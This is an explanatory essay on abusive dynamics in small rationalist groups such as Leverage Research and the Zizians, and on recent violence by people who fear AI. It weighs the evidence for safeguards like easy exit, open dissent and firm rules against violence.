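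Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups seem to have harmed nobody. She considers the wider community of thousands remarkably functional as a whole. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people and that their troubles just make better stories. Nobody seems to have compared the rate of abuse among rationalists with the rate in, say, churches or start-ups.

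Leverage Research, founded in 2011, had a few dozen staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. It tried to develop a complete theory of the mind, called Connection Theory, and staff used it on one another. They charted colleagues' beliefs and goals, and practised "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone briefly annoyed with a partner might report that they didn't love the partner, and then end the relationship.

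Some staff later came to believe that harmful mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Eventually people had to work around one another's beliefs about magic even when deciding whose turn it was to collect the groceries, and factions fought each other with occult rituals. The organisation broke up in 2019, and a much smaller institute continues under the same name.

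Zoe Curzi, a former member, wrote in her own 2021 account that people at Leverage thought they might be the only group with a real chance of saving the world, and that she had symptoms of trauma long after she left. These are former members' accounts, not court findings. Experiences also varied widely across Leverage's many small research teams, and Brennan's interviewees said that some teams stayed more or less normal to the end. They blamed no single leader. A trainer who broke a colleague down in a six-hour session might herself be losing sleep to panic attacks from her own training.

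Brent Dill was the dominant leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Interviewees described sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. One of them thought that more harm came from Dill's teaching that people always act from hidden selfish motives. This interviewee needed a long time to trust anyone again. But another member had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of building the camp, and he discovered that he could run a team of a dozen people. Someone whom a group has helped that much may be slow to admit that it is harming others.

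### The Zizians

The most notorious group is also among the smallest, and probably never had more than a couple of dozen members. Journalists call them the Zizians, after the blogger Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom they describe as the group's leader. WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025) describes them as radical computer scientists concerned with veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence.

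Police and reporters have linked the Zizians to six deaths. In November 2022, tenants in Vallejo, California, allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword. Lind shot two of them, killing one, a member of the group. That New Year's Eve, someone shot and killed the parents of Michelle Zajko, another member, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify against the tenants. Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland and a member of the group died in a shoot-out in Vermont.

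Prosecutors' allegations are narrower than the headlines suggest. They have charged Maximilian Snyder with murdering Lind and Teresa Youngblut with murdering Maland. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. According to The Independent, Zajko is accused of lying when she applied to buy the gun that killed Maland. The Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026) notes that Zajko was not charged with murdering her parents.

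Early in 2026, seven Zizians were in jail in three states awaiting trial (WHYY, *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*). In July, Youngblut's lawyer was still asking for evidence after 18 months (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). LaSota will represent herself in a federal gun case in Maryland (Fenton, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, 2026).

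Brennan thinks the Zizians turned violent because of what they believed. For years they had defended an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which they should escalate whenever someone threatened them. Scholars of abusive groups often treat beliefs as excuses and attribute the abuse to isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees rejected that explanation for their own groups. In the Zizians' case, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so LaSota had few chances to control him.

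Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, since it has no former members who could explain it. Its members were isolated and practised a form of meditation meant to let half the brain sleep at a time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the belief from the effects of how they lived. None of the killings appears to have been an attempt to stop AI. The case is therefore better evidence that a small, closed group can act on a bad argument than that fear of extinction makes people violent.

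### How members lose the freedom to object

People at Leverage lived together, which saved money, and they made friends and dated within the group. The organisation provided meals and transport and dealt with their mail. When a training session caused a breakdown, Leverage looked after the person. Each arrangement was convenient or kind, but together they meant that a researcher who fell out with her colleagues could lose her job, her home, her partner and the people who knew her secrets all at once. Some who left found they could hardly cope alone.

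Secrecy made this worse. Leverage's teams hid their research even from each other, so the healthier ones couldn't correct the others. Outsiders also contributed unintentionally. Members got tired of defending Leverage at parties, so they went to fewer of them and became more dependent on one another.

Dill could deliberately make a follower feel alone. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, he asked several others for their opinion. If three agreed with her and one did not, he sent the one who disagreed to talk to her, so she heard only from someone who thought he was right.

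Urgency gives people reasons to accept what they would otherwise refuse. Suppose someone believes a project has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people alive. That equals 8,000 lives saved on average, so a colleague's breakdown seems minor by comparison. But nobody can check the one-in-a-million estimate, and the project's leaders have every reason to exaggerate it. Dill convinced some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he was no longer depressed, which made almost any amount of their time and money seem worth spending on his mood.

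People who can't contribute directly may be especially vulnerable. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, but who can't get a job preventing it, may join any project that will have her. If she blames procrastination or trauma for her inability to contribute, she may let its members try to fix her mind. Many members of the groups Brennan studied were also poor, mentally ill or cut off from their families, and a disproportionate number were transgender. They had few other places to find help.

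Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously", meaning that they act on everything a belief implies, even if it requires breaking ordinary rules. This helped some of them prepare early for COVID-19. But people who set aside ordinary rules also lose a protection against acting on mistaken arguments. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that some rationalists still let others think for them, "but not to the typical authorities".

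A shared house and a belief in the cause don't always lead to abuse. Mike Blume was lonely, depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on it. The community helped him learn skills and become less depressed, and he now works as a programmer and donates to charities. When Brennan asked about daily life, someone from one of the healthier groups recalled learning to drive and getting a first programming job. People in or close to abusive groups recalled tense ten-hour conversations, including some about what it meant to take the last chip.

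Brennan concludes that groups stay healthier when they work on something outside themselves. Leverage's more practical teams, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, were less troubled than those that spent their days examining each other's minds. This may be partly because steadier people chose the practical teams. But a team that has to produce working software also finds out it is wrong when the software fails.

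### Attacks by people who fear AI

Some people who have threatened or attacked AI companies did not belong to a close group. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb over the fence of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside.

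Prosecutors say the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). He had allegedly written that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example" (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In June, police were looking for a young woman who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

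Five months before the attack, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a warning about Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI. Techdirt quotes him as saying that letting OpenAI build superintelligence would amount to "allowing the murder [of] people I love". Kirchner had publicly committed to nonviolence. In November 2025 he allegedly punched Matthew Hall, the group's new leader, who had refused to give him access to the group's money. According to Hall, Kirchner said the next day that nonviolence was no longer an option for him. Kirchner then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026 (Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

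Other incidents have followed. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Hindustan Times, July 2026) reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) described a September 2026 attack on a laboratory in which the intruders left graffiti about burning data centres. Such a slogan could come from someone who fears extinction, but also from someone who has lost a job or hates surveillance.

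Campaigners condemned the attack on Altman's home at once. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which led moderators to warn him. He held no role in the group and had attended no events (PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026)). Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

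Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that enthusiasts may also add to the desperation by describing disruptive AI as inevitable.

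Weiss-Blatt may be right about a few individuals. Hardly anyone who hears that AI could kill everyone becomes violent, but if one listener in ten million did, an audience of 100 million would include ten attackers. This gives speakers a reason to say what listeners can usefully do and to rule out violence, but only a weak reason to hide a danger they believe is real, since governments can't reduce a risk that nobody will describe.

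### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Nobody appears to have tested whether any safeguard keeps a community like this one from becoming abusive. The evidence for the most common suggestions comes from other settings and is stronger for some suggestions than for others.

Being able to leave is one of the best-supported protections against abuse. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that domestic violence fell by about 30% in American states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Some victims presumably left, and some violent spouses may have behaved better because their partners now could leave. A job differs from a marriage, but a researcher with savings, a lease in her own name and friends in other fields is similarly able to leave. Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate. An employer could help by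 not acting as its employees' landlord and by paying them enough to rent elsewhere.

Experiments also support open disagreement. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another. The answer was obvious, but when Asch had told everyone else in the room to give the same wrong answer, people went along with it about 37% of the time. If one other person answered correctly, they went along only about a quarter as often. Dill's trick worked by hiding such allies from anyone who objected. A director can reveal them by asking for written objections and circulating them to all the staff.

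Disagreeing with a group about one's job is harder than disagreeing about the length of a line, and one dissenter may not be enough. On the last day at Jonestown, a member named Christine Miller, who had nowhere else to go, argued in front of everyone that they should live. On the surviving tape of the meeting, the others shout her down.

The evidence on complaint channels is discouraging. Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev followed 805 American companies over 32 years to see what happened after they introduced programmes against sexual harassment. They assumed that an effective programme would help companies keep women managers. After companies set up formal complaint procedures, the number of women managers fell, probably because people who complained often faced retaliation. The number rose after companies trained managers to notice trouble and intervene.

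Complaints are harder to judge fairly in a small community. In 2018, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches rationalist techniques, had a panel of its former students consider complaints about Dill, and the panel did not exclude him. Later that year, after women published accounts of abuse, the centre banned him and admitted it had handled the matter badly. Outside investigators would have been less likely to know him or admire his work. An organisation that sets up a complaint channel should also check whether the people who use it still work there a year later.

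The case for independent therapists rests mostly on common sense. Under their codes of ethics, therapists should generally avoid treating people with whom they have another close relationship, because a therapist who is also a boss or a friend has other interests to protect. Leverage's staff acted as therapists to their colleagues. An outside therapist would have no reason to defend Connection Theory and might question practices such as six-hour sessions. This would help only if the client could speak freely, so employers should make clear that confidentiality agreements don't prevent staff from telling a therapist how work is affecting them.

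Firm rules against violence are easy to adopt, and they seem to help groups act quickly. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, one of its founders, and told the police and several AI companies that he might be dangerous. PauseAI goes further and forbids its volunteers to break the law at all. Brennan similarly suggests that rationalists should agree never to do certain things, such as murder, even when they can't find the flaw in an argument for doing them.

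But a rule can't restrain people who leave. Moreno-Gama stopped posting on Stop AI's forum several months before the attack he is accused of. PauseAI argues that peaceful groups still prevent violence, because without them frightened people would act alone and nobody would urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, also says that nonviolent organising gives people something else to do. That is plausible, but Kirchner and Moreno-Gama had both found such groups, and nobody can count the people these groups have kept from violence.

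Friends outside an abusive group can also help. Brennan advises them to stay in touch with a member and talk about ordinary things instead of making her defend the group. This fits Hall's finding that attacks from outside can push members closer together. If a friend keeps inviting her to dinner, she has someone to ask whether demons are real, and perhaps a place to stay if she decides to leave.
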